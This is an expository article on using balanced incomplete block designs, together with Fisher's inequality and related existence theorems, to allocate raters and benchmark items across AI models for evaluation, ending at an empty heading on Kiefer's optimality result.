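# Balanced incomplete block designs for allocating raters and benchmark items across AI models

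## How a balanced incomplete block design maps onto models, raters and items

A balanced incomplete block design is a plan for comparing several things that can't all be compared at once. It arranges them in small groups of equal size so that every pair appears together in the same number of groups. Statisticians developed these designs in the 1930s for experiments on crops and animals. Evaluators of AI models now face a similar problem. They have a set of models, a benchmark made up of items (prompts, questions or tasks), and a limited supply of raters, who score or compare the models' outputs. Sometimes an AI system, called an LLM judge, replaces the raters.

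In a complete plan, every rater reads every model's output on every item. Seven models on 100 items make 700 outputs, and seven raters who each read all of them produce 4,900 ratings. This is feasible when each judgment is quick. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how sensitive language models are to the wording of prompts, three students checked short answers for correctness. They supplied a total of 10,800 labels in about six hours each, or about six seconds per label. Nobody can judge a long essay or a legal memo at that speed, so the evaluator has to decide which raters judge which of those outputs.

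Some people favor exact balance between pairs of models when allocating comparisons, while others think approximate balance is good enough. A third group would choose each comparison based on the results so far, and a fourth would worry less about allocation and use a statistical model to correct for differences between raters afterwards. Exact balance is the natural place to start because it is the easiest to define.

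### Seven models and seven raters

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare seven models, A to G, using seven raters who each have time for only three models. The evaluator could assign the models as follows.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | ABC | ADE | AFG | BDF | BEG | CDG | CEF |

Rater 1 evaluates model A alongside B and C, rater 2 evaluates it alongside D and E, and rater 3 evaluates it alongside F and G, so A is paired with every other model exactly once. The same is true of B through G. Seven models form 21 possible pairs. Each rater covers three of them, and together the seven raters cover all 21 without repeating any. Yates's *Incomplete Randomized Blocks* (1936) printed this same arrangement for seven treatments.

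"Treatment" is the statistician's word for whatever an experiment compares, here the models. A block is a set of treatments that share the same conditions, here the three models that one rater reads. Five letters describe the plan:

- v is the number of models (7).
- b is the number of blocks (7).
- k is the number of models in each block (3).
- r is the number of blocks in which each model appears (3).
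- λ is the number of blocks that each pair of models shares (1).

The design is incomplete because k is smaller than v, and balanced because λ is the same for every pair. The letters are easy to confuse in this example because v happens to equal b, and k happens to equal r. All five values differ in another of Yates's arrangements, which puts six treatments (v) into ten blocks (b) of three (k), so that each treatment appears five times (r) and each pair appears together twice (λ).

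The parameters must satisfy two equations. Counting the places in the plan by model and then by block gives vr = bk, or 21 = 21 in the example. Counting the partners of one model gives r(k − 1) = λ(v − 1), or 3 × 2 = 1 × 6. These equations rule out many combinations of numbers, and Fisher's inequality, which requires at least as many blocks as models, rules out others.

Equal workloads do not guarantee balance. If the seven raters had been assigned ABC, BCD, CDE, DEF, EFG, FGA and GAB, each rater would still have three models and each model three raters. But A and B would share two raters, A and C one, and A and D none.

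Even if A and D never share a block, they can be compared indirectly through C, which shares one block with A and another with D. A design is connected if a chain of shared blocks links every pair of models, as it does in every balanced design. A disconnected design is a serious mistake because it cannot compare models that no such chain links. If raters 1 to 3 read only A, B and C while raters 4 to 7 read only D, E, F and G, no number of ratings could show whether A is better than D or just had more lenient raters.

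### Fields, litters and readers

The designs come from agricultural research. At Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, Ronald Fisher developed the randomized block trial, which divides a field into blocks of similar soil and grows every variety of a crop in every block. A fertile block raises the yield of all the varieties alike, so differences in fertility between blocks don't affect the comparison. Rau (2009), in *R. A. Fisher, Design Theory, and the Indian Connection*, points out that testing every treatment in every block could be prohibitively expensive, and that the incomplete design avoided this problem. The notation reflects this history, since v stood for varieties and r for replications. Rau also identifies the seven-treatment plan with the Fano plane, a figure of seven points and seven lines with three points on each line.

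Land was only part of Yates's motive for the balanced designs, because other kinds of block have stricter size limits. He observed that a field block has no definite natural limit, although it controls fertility less well as it grows. *A new method of arranging variety trials involving a large number of varieties*, also from 1936, describes a related family of plans with small blocks for trials of many crop varieties. By contrast, a sow cannot be relied on for more than six or eight suitable piglets, human twins come in twos, and a leaf has two halves on which to test a virus. In one set of rat data that Yates examined, only four of 43 litters had more than seven animals. An experimenter with eight treatments and litters of six cannot fit every treatment into one litter.

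When each human rater is a block, the rater's attention limits the block's size, much as the number of animals born limits the size of a litter. The evaluator cannot enlarge the block the way an experimenter can enlarge a block in a field by redrawing its boundary. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gave much the same reason for using small blocks in food tasting, where people judge more easily and have less sensory fatigue when they taste few samples at a time.

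Fisher studied the combinatorics of incomplete block designs in *An Examination of the Different Possible Solutions of a Problem in Incomplete Blocks* (1940). Theorem of the Day, a website on mathematical results, dates Fisher's inequality to the same year.

### A rater as a block, or an item as a block

Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, describe blocks as "an unavoidable nuisance", a feature of the material that the experimenter did not choose and does not want to study. AI evaluation has at least two such nuisances, either of which can serve as the block. Raters differ in severity, with some scoring all models lower than others do, and items differ in difficulty.

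If the rater is the block, the table above applies unchanged. Rater 1 reads A, B and C, and the block effect is that rater's severity. With 100 items, each rater reads 300 outputs instead of 700, and the total falls from 4,900 ratings to 2,100. This saves only human reading time, since every model must still answer every item.

If the item is the block, the seven columns of the table stand for seven items or, more realistically, seven batches of items. The first batch goes only to A, B and C, the second only to A, D and E, and so on. The block effect is now the difficulty of the batch. This design requires fewer model runs as well as fewer scores, so it makes sense even when a program does the scoring.

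The choice of block matters because comparing models within a block removes only the effect of the nuisance factor that the block holds constant. If rater 1 reads model A's answers to easy items and model B's answers to hard ones, both models face the same severity, but A has an advantage that the design does not remove. Conversely, if A, B and C all answer the same item but a different rater scores each answer, a lenient rater can raise one model's score.

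*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical options for assigning machine translations to raters, who are professional translators marking the errors in each system's output. With no grouping, a lenient rater may by chance get most of one system's translations. If each rater gets equal numbers of outputs from every system, though possibly from different documents, differences in raters' general severity cancel out. If a single rater gets all the systems' translations of the same document, reactions that depend on the document also cancel out, such as a rater's strict views on style in a particular field. The paper strongly recommends this last arrangement. An earlier study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), likewise advises giving all systems the same sentences and, where possible, the same raters.

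Each group in Riley and colleagues' study was complete because it contained all 15 English-to-German translation systems. The same logic applies to incomplete groups, where one rater would read translations of a document from three of the 15 systems and other raters would read different sets of three. A block is then one rater on one item, and its effect absorbs the rater's severity, the item's difficulty and that rater's reaction to that item. Many evaluations already work this way with two outputs per block (k = 2). In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), raters saw one user query with two outputs and picked the better or declared a tie. Three raters judged each pair, and the study used 428 raters in total.

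But a plain block design has only one grouping, so an evaluator who treats raters as blocks must handle items some other way, and vice versa. Yates contrasted block designs with the Latin square, which handles two crossed groupings. With seven models, seven raters and seven items would form the rows and columns of a square, and each model would appear once in every row and once in every column. Rater severity and item difficulty would then both cancel out of comparisons between models. However, every rater must read output from all seven models, and eXtension's *Introduction to Randomization and Layout*, a guide for plant breeders, lists the need for equal numbers of rows and columns as the method's major disadvantage.

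Raters can also be the treatments. For their English–German data, Riley and colleagues divided 181 documents into seven sets and assigned three of their seven raters to each set, with each rater covering three sets. These counts match those in the seven-model example, but matching counts alone do not make a plan balanced. Since every system appears in every set, the evaluator has to consider which raters share sets.

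Under any of these mappings, a single item gives little evidence about how the models rank. When two of the English–German raters ranked the systems on one document, their rankings agreed with an average Kendall's tau of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no association. Over all the documents that both had rated, tau was 0.69. A serious evaluation would therefore repeat the seven-block plan over many items. It would also randomize which model gets which letter, which rater gets which block, and the order in which the outputs appear. Yates treated randomization as part of the design because it keeps the plan from favoring any treatment and makes the estimate of error unbiased.

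### Two statistical models

An incomplete plan leaves a problem that a complete one avoids. When all seven raters read all seven models, a severe rater lowers every average equally. When a severe rater reads only A, B and C, those three suffer alone. The analysis has to put this right, and for numerical scores it usually starts from an additive statistical model:

score = model effect + block effect + noise

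In Bailey and Cameron's version, the noise has mean zero, has the same variance σ² for every score, and is uncorrelated between scores. If the design is connected, the ratings determine the differences between models, but not the model effects themselves, because adding a point to every block effect and subtracting a point from every model effect would leave all the scores unchanged.

An invented example shows why the correction is needed. Suppose model A's true score is 7 out of 10 and every other model's is 6. Rater 1 marks everything three points low, the other raters score accurately, and there is no noise. Rater 1 therefore gives A a 4 and gives B and C a 3 each. The raw averages are 6 for A, 5 for B and C, and 6 for D, E, F and G. A appears to tie with four models that it should beat, and B and C appear worse than those four models when they are equally good.

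Yates gave a method simple enough for hand calculation. The evaluator multiplies a model's total score by k, then subtracts the totals of all the blocks in which it appears. For A, the total is 18 and its three blocks sum to 10, 19 and 19, so the result is 54 − 48 = 6. For B, it is 45 − 46 = −1, and every other model also comes to −1. Dividing by λv, which is 7 here, gives 6/7 for A and −1/7 for each of the others, a gap of exactly one point, as it should be. The evaluator can also use the same data to estimate the differences between blocks and so learn which raters are severe. With real, noisy scores, the estimates are only approximate, and somewhat less precise than those from a complete design with the same number of ratings and the same noise.

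Often there are no scores, because raters only say which of two outputs is better. The usual tool for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a positive strength π and sets

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If θ is the logarithm of a model's strength π, the log-odds that model i beats model j are θᵢ − θⱼ. A model three times as strong as another wins three comparisons in four on average. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952, in a paper whose title, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists it, begins "The rank analysis of incomplete block designs". A pairwise comparison is a block of size two. For seven models, the balanced design with k = 2 and λ = 1 has 21 blocks, and each model appears in six of them.

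The two statistical models are closely related. Subtracting one score from another in the same block removes the block effect and leaves the difference between the AI models plus some noise. If the rater prefers whichever output would have scored higher, and the difference in noise follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the noise is normally distributed, the result is the older model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which according to Bradley gives very similar results in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews other derivations of the formula, which Bradley credits Ernst Zermelo with first proposing, for chess, in 1929.

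The Bradley–Terry model does not require balance. Bradley reports a taste test of four versions of a product with 140 comparisons of the first and second versions, none of the third and fourth, and between 54 and 63 of each of the other four pairs. Because the design was connected, the model could still estimate all four strengths. The estimates of 0.229 for the third version and 0.143 for the fourth imply that tasters would prefer the third to the fourth about 62 percent of the time. Bradley adds that balanced experiments are more efficient when all the comparisons are of equal interest.

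In a block of three, a rater who ranks A over B over C has in effect chosen A from all three and then B from the remaining two. Bradley and Terry proposed multiplying the probabilities of these two choices, π_A / (π_A + π_B + π_C) and π_B / (π_B + π_C). Treating the ranking as three separate pairwise wins would overstate the evidence, because A's win over C follows from the other two.

### The assumptions

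A balanced plan gives fair comparisons if six conditions hold. Most of them apply to both the additive statistical model and the Bradley–Terry model, and the others apply to just one or the other.

1. Block effects are additive. A severe rater takes the same number of points off every model, and a hard item does the same. Riley and colleagues give a reason for doubt: what one translator marks as a minor error another marks as a major one. The penalty for severity then grows with the number of errors, and a flawless translation escapes it altogether.

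2. The noise is equally large for all models and all blocks. Yates took square roots of his lesion counts and rat scores before analyzing them, a common step with counts, whose scatter tends to grow with their size. Ratings of AI models raise the same question if some raters are careless or some models erratic.

3. Judgments are independent once the model and block effects are accounted for. A rater who has just read an excellent answer and marks the next one down for it breaks this condition.

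4. There is no rater-by-model interaction, meaning that raters may differ in general severity but have no particular liking or dislike for some models. Bradley retells an early experiment in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first taster preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second taster in seven of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, which looks like near equality and conceals a strong disagreement. In an incomplete design the danger is greater, because the raters who like a model may be the only ones who see it.

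5. Items are exchangeable, so that swapping one for another would not change the distribution of the results. The block effect can absorb an item that is hard for everyone. It cannot absorb a coding task that happens to suit model A. If that task goes only to A, B and C, it counts against B and C and leaves the other four untouched.

6. The evaluator carries out the plan in full. Experimenters have never been able to rely on this. The table of rat litters that Yates used has a symbol for litters that died or were eaten before testing, and the survey *General methods of analysis for incomplete block designs* includes adjustments for missing and mixed-up plots. Raters quit, and models time out or refuse to answer. If rater 1 drops out of the seven-model plan, A, B and C never meet one another. The design is still connected, since A and B have each met D, but it is no longer balanced, and the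 simple hand calculation no longer applies.

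## Fisher's inequality and the limits on which balanced designs exist

For many combinations of models, raters and workloads, no balanced plan exists. Some combinations fail on simple arithmetic. Others pass the arithmetic but violate Fisher's inequality, and a few pass both tests and are still impossible. An evaluator who wants exact balance therefore has to check the numbers before recruiting raters.

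### The counting rules

*Constructing Block Designs from Complete Graphs* (Glancy and Holder, 2026) derives the two counting rules, bk = vr and λ(v − 1) = r(k − 1), in a few lines, each by counting the same thing in two ways. The first rule counts the places in the design, which number k in each of the b blocks, or r for each of the v models. The second counts the times one model shares a block with another, which number k − 1 in each of its r blocks, or λ with each of the v − 1 other models.

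The evaluator therefore chooses only v, k and λ, and the rest follows:

r = λ(v − 1) / (k − 1)

b = λv(v − 1) / (k(k − 1))

Both results must be whole numbers, and this requirement alone makes the size of the smallest balanced plan vary irregularly with the number of models. Here are the smallest balanced plans for raters who read three models each.

| Models (v) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
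|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks shared by each pair (λ) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Blocks needed (b) | 7 | 56 | 12 | 30 | 55 | 44 | 26 |

With eight models in blocks of three, r is a whole number only if λ is even, and b is a whole number only if λ is a multiple of three. So λ is at least six, and the plan needs at least 56 blocks, which is every possible set of three. With nine models, the minimum is 12 blocks. According to Hanani's *On Covering of Balanced Incomplete Block Designs*, any plan with blocks of three or four exists if it satisfies the counting rules, so all the plans in the table exist.

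Yates noted that a balanced grouping is possible for any number of treatments and any block size, though it is likely to need many blocks. Using every possible set of k models once always gives a balanced design, but for 20 models in blocks of four, this takes 4,845 blocks. The evaluator needs to know whether a balanced design exists with few enough blocks to be practical.

### Fisher's inequality

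Suppose there are v = 21 models, each rater reads six of them, and exactly one rater should read each pair of models. Each model then needs r = 20/5 = 4 raters, and the design needs b = 21 × 4/6 = 14 raters in total. Both are whole numbers, but no such design exists, according to the lecture notes of the *2014 PhD Summer School in Discrete Mathematics*, because Fisher's inequality requires at least as many raters as models (b ≥ v).

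The proof starts by writing the plan as a table of zeros and ones, the incidence matrix M, with a row for each model and a column for each block. An entry is 1 if the block contains the model. For the plan with seven models and seven raters, M looks like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
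| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

1. Multiply M by its transpose Mᵀ. The entry of MMᵀ in row i and column j is the number of blocks that contain both model i and model j. It is r on the diagonal and λ everywhere else (3 and 1 in the example).

2. Find the determinant of MMᵀ. Subtract the first column from each of the others, then add all the other rows to the first row. Neither operation changes the determinant. The first row is now r + (v − 1)λ followed by zeros, and every other diagonal entry is r − λ, with nothing but zeros above the diagonal. The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, (r + (v − 1)λ)(r − λ)^(v−1).

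3. Simplify it. The second counting rule says that (v − 1)λ = r(k − 1), so the first factor is r + r(k − 1) = rk. The determinant is therefore rk(r − λ)^(v−1). In the example it is 3 × 3 × 2⁶ = 576.

4. Check that it is not zero. Since k is smaller than v, the second counting rule makes r larger than λ, so no factor is zero.

5. Compare ranks. A v-by-v matrix whose determinant is not zero has rank v. The rank of MMᵀ cannot exceed the rank of M, and the rank of M cannot exceed its number of columns, b. Hence v ≤ b.

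Theorem of the Day credits this proof to Raj Chandra Bose, who published it in 1949, nine years after Fisher's paper.

The same argument can be made without determinants. If there were fewer blocks than models, an evaluator could assign each model a number, not all of them zero, so that the numbers in every block added up to zero, because b such equations in more than b unknowns always have a nonzero solution. The squares of the block totals would then also add up to zero. But in a balanced design, the sum of those squares equals (r − λ) times the sum of the squared numbers, plus λ times the square of their overall sum, which is positive. So there cannot be fewer blocks than models.

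The argument requires incomplete blocks. If k equals v, then r equals λ and the determinant is zero, so the argument fails. Fisher's inequality can itself fail in that case, because a single rater who reads all the models covers every pair equally with just one block.

Because bk = vr, b/v equals r/k, so b ≥ v holds exactly when r ≥ k. Shrikhande (1950) lists both forms in *The Impossibility of Certain Symmetrical Balanced Incomplete Block Designs*. When raters are the blocks, r ≥ k means that the number of raters per model must be at least the number of models per rater. Combining r ≥ k with the second counting rule limits the block size to k ≤ ½(1 + √(1 + 4λ(v − 1))). With 20 models and exactly one rater shared by each pair, each rater can evaluate at most four models.

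### Few raters, many models

An evaluator with 12 raters and 20 models cannot use a balanced incomplete block design, however many models each rater scores, because Fisher's inequality requires at least as many raters (the blocks) as models. Giving raters different numbers of models doesn't help, because the inequality still holds as long as every pair of models shares the same number of raters and no rater scores all the models.

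Recruiting eight more raters helps little. For 20 models, the second counting rule is 19λ = r(k − 1). Since 19 is prime and k − 1 is less than 19, r must be a multiple of 19. Every model therefore needs at least 19 raters, so the plan needs at least 380 judgments per item. With 20 raters, the only balanced incomplete plan has each rater read all but one of the models. With 38 raters, each can read ten.

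The inequality sets a minimum number of blocks, regardless of how many judgments each block contains. Glancy and Holder give a plan for 16 models in 20 blocks of four, in which every pair of models appears together once. Twenty raters could carry it out with 80 judgments per item. Fifteen raters who each read 12 of the 16 models would supply 180 judgments, but their design could not be balanced because there are fewer raters than models. An evaluator who needs balance is therefore better off with many raters who each judge a few models than with a few raters who each judge many.

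That changes if a block is one rater judging one item instead of one rater's work for the whole study. Twelve raters and 100 items then give up to 1,200 blocks. The raters could complete a 95-block plan for 20 models with about eight blocks each, and every comparison would still be between outputs that the same person read on the same item.

The inequality never constrains pairwise comparison. With k = 2, each model appears in λ(v − 1) blocks, which is at least two, the block size, when there are three or more models. The inequality seldom constrains designs that use items as blocks, because most benchmarks have far more items than there are models to test. It can do so when an evaluator groups the items into a few large batches and gives each batch to its own set of models. A benchmark divided into 12 batches has the same limit as a panel of 12 raters.

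### Plans that pass both tests and do not exist

Shrikhande described the counting rules and Fisher's inequality as necessary but not sufficient for a design to exist. One case in Shrikhande's paper has 22 treatments in 22 blocks of seven, with every pair of treatments appearing together in two blocks. It satisfies the counting rules (7 × 6 = 2 × 21) and b ≥ v, but Hussain had already shown that no such design exists, essentially by working through the possibilities.

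The determinant gives a quicker proof. When b = v, the matrix M is square, so det(MMᵀ) = (det M)². Since det M is a whole number, det(MMᵀ) must be a perfect square. In such a design r = k, so det(MMᵀ) equals k²(k − λ)^(v−1), which is 49 × 5²¹ for the 22-model plan. This is not a perfect square, because 21 is odd and 5 is not a square. In general, if v is even and b = v, then k − λ must be a square. The same test rules out 46 treatments in 46 blocks of ten with λ = 2, which was the last undecided design with b = v in the tables of Fisher and Yates until Shrikhande's paper settled it.

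For odd v the exponent v − 1 is even and this test has no force. Chowla and Ryser (1950), in *Combinatorial Problems*, extended an earlier result of Bruck and Ryser to cover the odd case, and the combined result is the Bruck–Ryser–Chowla theorem. If v leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, a design with b = v can exist only if the equation

x² + λz² = (k − λ)y²

has a solution in whole numbers that are not all zero. If the remainder is 1, the sign of the λ term changes.

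Fisher's inequality rules out balanced designs with fewer blocks than models. Suppose an evaluator has 55 models and raters who can read ten each. Eleven raters would be enough to cover every model twice, but 11 blocks are far too few for balance. With λ = 1, the counting rules give r = 54/9 = 6 and b = 33, which violates the inequality because 33 is less than 55. With λ = 2, they give r = 12 and b = 66, which satisfies it.

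The argument that the 66-block plan is impossible starts with a hypothetical larger plan that has 67 models in 67 blocks of 12, where every pair meets twice. In a design with b = v, any two blocks have exactly λ models in common, which here is two. Deleting one block and its 12 models therefore removes two models from each of the other 66 blocks, leaving 55 models in blocks of ten. Every remaining pair still meets twice, so the 67-model plan would yield the 66-block plan for 55 models.

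The argument depends on the reverse, that a 55-model plan would yield a 67-model one. Hall and Connor (1954) proved this for λ = 2 in *An Embedding Theorem for Balanced Incomplete Block Designs*. They showed that every balanced design with v = ½k(k + 1), b = ½(k + 1)(k + 2), r = k + 2 and λ = 2 can be obtained by such a deletion from a larger design with b = v. Setting k = 10 gives v = 55, b = 66 and r = 12.

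So the 55-model plan exists only if the 67-model plan does. Dividing 67 by 4 leaves 3, and k − λ is 12 − 2 = 10, so the Bruck–Ryser–Chowla equation is

x² + 2z² = 10y²

Suppose the equation had a nonzero solution, with any common factor divided out. The right side is a multiple of 5. A square leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5, and twice a square leaves 0, 2 or 3, so x² + 2z² can be a multiple of 5 only if x and z both are. Then the left side is a multiple of 25, so y must also be a multiple of 5. This contradicts the assumption that x, y and z have no common factor. The equation therefore has no nonzero solution, and neither the 67-model plan nor the 55-model plan exists.

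Hall and Connor's theorem is needed here because the reverse step can fail for other values of λ. A design with r = k + λ, which *Linearly Embeddable Designs* (2016) calls quasi-residual, always has the parameters of a remnant of a larger design. But with λ = 3, Bhattacharya found a design for 16 treatments in 24 blocks of six in which two blocks share four treatments. No remnant can contain such a pair, because any two blocks of the larger design would share only three treatments.

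Smaller panels have this problem too. With k = 5, Hall and Connor's formulas describe a plan for 15 models in 21 blocks of five, with λ = 2. That plan would extend to the 22-model plan that the determinant rules out, so it can't exist either. The counting rules exclude λ = 1 and λ = 3, so the smallest balanced plan for 15 models in blocks of five has λ = 4 and 42 blocks, twice as many as the counting rules alone suggest. Hanani's results guarantee that the 42-block plan exists.

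For 55 models in blocks of ten, the next candidate has λ = 3 and 99 blocks, but passing the counting rules doesn't guarantee that this design exists either. Allowing block sizes to differ slightly works better. A balanced design exists for 56 models in 56 blocks of 11, with λ = 2. If one model is left out, each pair of the remaining 55 still shares two raters, with 11 raters reading ten models and 45 reading 11. This takes 605 judgments per item, compared with 660 for the design that doesn't exist. Because the blocks differ in size, the result is no longer a balanced incomplete block design, and the comparisons are not all equally precise.

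### Twenty models, then a twenty-first

For 20 models in blocks of four, r = 19λ/3, so λ must be a multiple of three. The smallest plan has λ = 3, r = 19 and b = 95. Matsubara and Kadowaki (2026), in *A Method of Construction of Pairwise Additive Balanced Incomplete Block Designs*, build one from a generalized Hadamard matrix, here a 20-by-20 table filled with five symbols. Each row stands for a model, and any two rows have the same symbol in exactly four columns. One of these is the first column, which has the same symbol in all 20 rows and is left out. Each of the other 19 columns sorts the models into five blocks of four, one for each symbol. This gives 19 × 5 = 95 blocks, and any two models share exactly three of them.

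The construction also suits a panel of five raters and a benchmark of 95 items. On each item, the raters divide the 20 models among themselves, four each, and the groups rotate from item to item. Each rater judges all 95 blocks over the course of the benchmark, so each rater's own assignments are balanced. Merging the groups of any two raters on each item produces blocks of eight that are also balanced. The full set of assignments takes 1,900 judgments. This was one of 18 cases for which Matsubara and Kadowaki knew of no earlier construction.

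Suppose a developer releases a 21st model after the raters have finished. The smallest plan that the counting rules allow for 21 models in blocks of four has λ = 3, r = 20 and b = 105. That is ten more blocks than before, but adding ten blocks to the finished plan would not be enough, because the new model must appear in 20 blocks.

A 105-block plan that includes the new model cannot keep all 95 finished blocks. The new model must appear in 20 blocks, each with three old models, and every pair of old models has already appeared together the required three times. Only 85 blocks in the new plan leave the new model out, so at most 85 of the finished blocks can be reused. The evaluator must therefore discard at least ten blocks and commission at least 20 new ones, and these counts don't guarantee that as many as 85 can be reused. Keeping all 95 would force λ up to its next permitted value, six,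 and the plan would grow to 210 blocks. Adding one model would then require at least 115 new blocks, more than the original study used.

Blocks of two avoid the problem, because a block that contains the new model includes only one old model. Comparing every pair of 20 models once takes 190 blocks. Adding a 21st model takes 20 more, one for each existing model, which brings the total to 210, and the first 190 stay valid. This is a strong practical reason to use k = 2 for an evaluator who expects new models every few weeks.

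Removing a model is less trouble. If a developer withdraws one of the 20, each remaining pair still appears together in three blocks. Only 19 of the 95 blocks change, each shrinking to three models.

### What the existence theorems promise

Impossible plans like the one for 55 models become rarer as the number of models grows. Hanani's *On Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with Large Number of Elements* records an old conjecture that, for any given k and λ, the counting rules are sufficient for a design to exist once v is large enough. Richard Wilson proved it in 1975 for λ = 1 and every block size. Peter Keevash's *The existence of designs* (2014) extended this to designs that balance triples or larger sets of treatments instead of pairs, and his *Ramsey theorem for designs* (2017) states the result for every λ.

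The theorem guarantees a design only when the number of models is large enough. Ten years after the original proof, *A short proof of the existence of designs* (Keevash, 2024) gave a new proof with an explicit threshold, which improved on earlier bounds. For blocks of six in which every pair meets once, that threshold is a number with about 870 million digits.

For designs of realistic size, evaluators depend on results for particular block sizes. Hanani's results show that the counting rules are sufficient in every case for blocks of three or four, and they are also sufficient for blocks of five with λ = 1. They are not sufficient for blocks of six with λ = 1. The counting rules and Fisher's inequality both allow 36 models in 42 blocks, but the earlier theorem of Bruck and Ryser rules this design out. They also allow 46 models in 69 blocks, but a computer search found that no such design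 exists.

In *Steiner systems S(2,6,226) and S(2,6,441) exist*, Banakh, Hetman and Ravsky (2025) began with 29 values of v for which nobody knew whether a plan with blocks of six and λ = 1 exists. Their search found plans for 226 and 441 models. The smallest values still open were 51 and 61, which are plausible numbers of models for a large leaderboard. For example, 51 models and 85 raters who read six each meet the counting conditions for a balanced plan, but it was not known whether one exists.

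## The case for comparing every pair of models equally often

A balanced plan can be hard to find, and the smallest one may need more judgments than an evaluator would otherwise collect. The main argument for using one anyway is the mathematical result that, if the additive statistical model holds, a balanced plan estimates every difference between two AI models equally precisely, and no other plan with the same number of models, blocks and judgments per block is more precise on average. UniCBE and CyclicJudge, two recent methods for evaluating language models, spread comparisons or judges evenly for related reasons.

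### Adjusting scores for rater severity

Yates's hand calculation gave the right answer in the seven-model example, and a little algebra shows that it works for every balanced design. Let τᵢ be the effect of model i, measured from the average of all the models, so that the effects sum to zero. The model's total score, Tᵢ, contains τᵢ r times, plus the severity of each of its r raters. Each of those raters' block totals contains that rater's severity k times. Dividing the block totals by k and subtracting them from Tᵢ therefore cancels the severities exactly:

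Qᵢ = Tᵢ − (1/k) × (sum of the totals of the blocks that contain model i)

The block totals also contain the effects of the models. Model i appears in r of them and every other model in λ of them. Since the other models' effects sum to −τᵢ, the expected value of Qᵢ is

rτᵢ − (1/k)(rτᵢ − λτᵢ) = τᵢ(r(k − 1) + λ)/k

The second counting rule replaces r(k − 1) with λ(v − 1), which leaves λvτᵢ/k. Multiplying by k/(λv) then gives the adjusted estimate:

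estimate of τᵢ = (k/λv)Qᵢ

Purdue University's *Least Squares Estimation* gives the same formula for the least squares solution, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the observed scores and those the statistical model predicts. The formula is this short only because every other AI model enters Qᵢ with the same weight, λ. For an unbalanced plan, the evaluator has to solve simultaneous equations. That mattered when people did the arithmetic by hand, but a computer can do it almost instantly.

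Raw averages do not remove rater severity, even in a balanced plan. In the earlier example, model A lost its one-point lead over D because one rater marked everything three points low. Repeating the plan on 100 items does not reduce this error if the same raters keep reading the same models, because averaging over more items reduces only the noise.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by rotating the blocks. Rater 1 reads A, B and C on the first item, A, D and E on the second, and so on through all seven blocks. The other raters rotate in the same way. After seven items, each rater has read each model three times, so severity affects all the raw averages equally. Adjustment is still useful because a rater may be unusually strict about one item. Treating each rater's work on each item as a separate block removes that effect too.

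### The precision of each comparison

The adjusted difference between A and B in the example is (3/7)(Q_A − Q_B). Rater 1, who reads both, contributes A's score minus B's, which has a variance of 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in one score. Raters 2 and 3 read A but not B. Each contributes A's score minus the average of the rater's three scores, which has a variance of 2σ²/3. Raters 4 and 5 read B but not A, and each adds the same variance. Raters 6 and 7, who read neither, contribute nothing. The variance of Q_A − Q_B is therefore 14σ²/3, and multiplying by (3/7)² gives 6σ²/7 for the adjusted difference. Rater 1's scores alone would give 2σ², so more than half of the information about the difference between A and B comes from raters who read only one of them.

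In any balanced design, two models share λ blocks, and 2(r − λ) blocks contain just one of them. Adding up the contributions in the same way gives

variance of an estimated difference = 2kσ²/(λv)

This formula is the same for every pair of models. *Incomplete-Block Designs*, a textbook chapter, also states the converse, that an incomplete design with equal replication gives every difference the same variance only if it is balanced. A leaderboard based on a balanced plan can therefore use one margin of error for all its comparisons. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point and is independent across items, the standard error of a difference is 0.93 points on one item and 0.09 points over 100 items.

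A complete design with r judgments per model would give a variance of 2σ²/r. Dividing this by the variance for the balanced plan gives the efficiency factor:

E = λv/(rk) = v(k − 1)/(k(v − 1))

For seven models in blocks of three, the efficiency factor E is 14/18, or 0.78, so the incomplete plan needs about 29 percent more judgments to match the precision of a complete one. Efficiency rises with block size. With 20 models, E is 0.53 for blocks of two, 0.79 for blocks of four and 0.95 for blocks of ten. Blocks of two make it easy to add new models, but they lose almost half the information when raters give numerical scores.

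The efficiency factor assumes that the noise is the same in both designs, although smaller blocks may well reduce it. *Incomplete-Block Designs* compares seven blocks of three with three blocks of seven, each of which uses 21 judgments. The smaller blocks give more precise comparisons if their noise variance is less than 7/9 of the larger blocks' variance. The reduction might easily be that large if raters find it tiring to keep seven essays in mind. LLM judges can also process only a limited amount of text at once, and *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) suggests incomplete block designs as a possible solution.

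Adjustment can also make the estimates worse when raters hardly differ. Suppose rater severity has variance s². In the seven-model plan, the difference between two raw averages has a variance of 2σ²/3 + 4s²/9, compared with 6σ²/7 after adjustment. Adjustment therefore helps only if s² is more than 3/7 of σ². This threshold falls as the same raters read more items. With 100 items, adjustment helps if the standard deviation of severity is more than about 7 percent of the noise standard deviation.

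### Kiefer's optimality result

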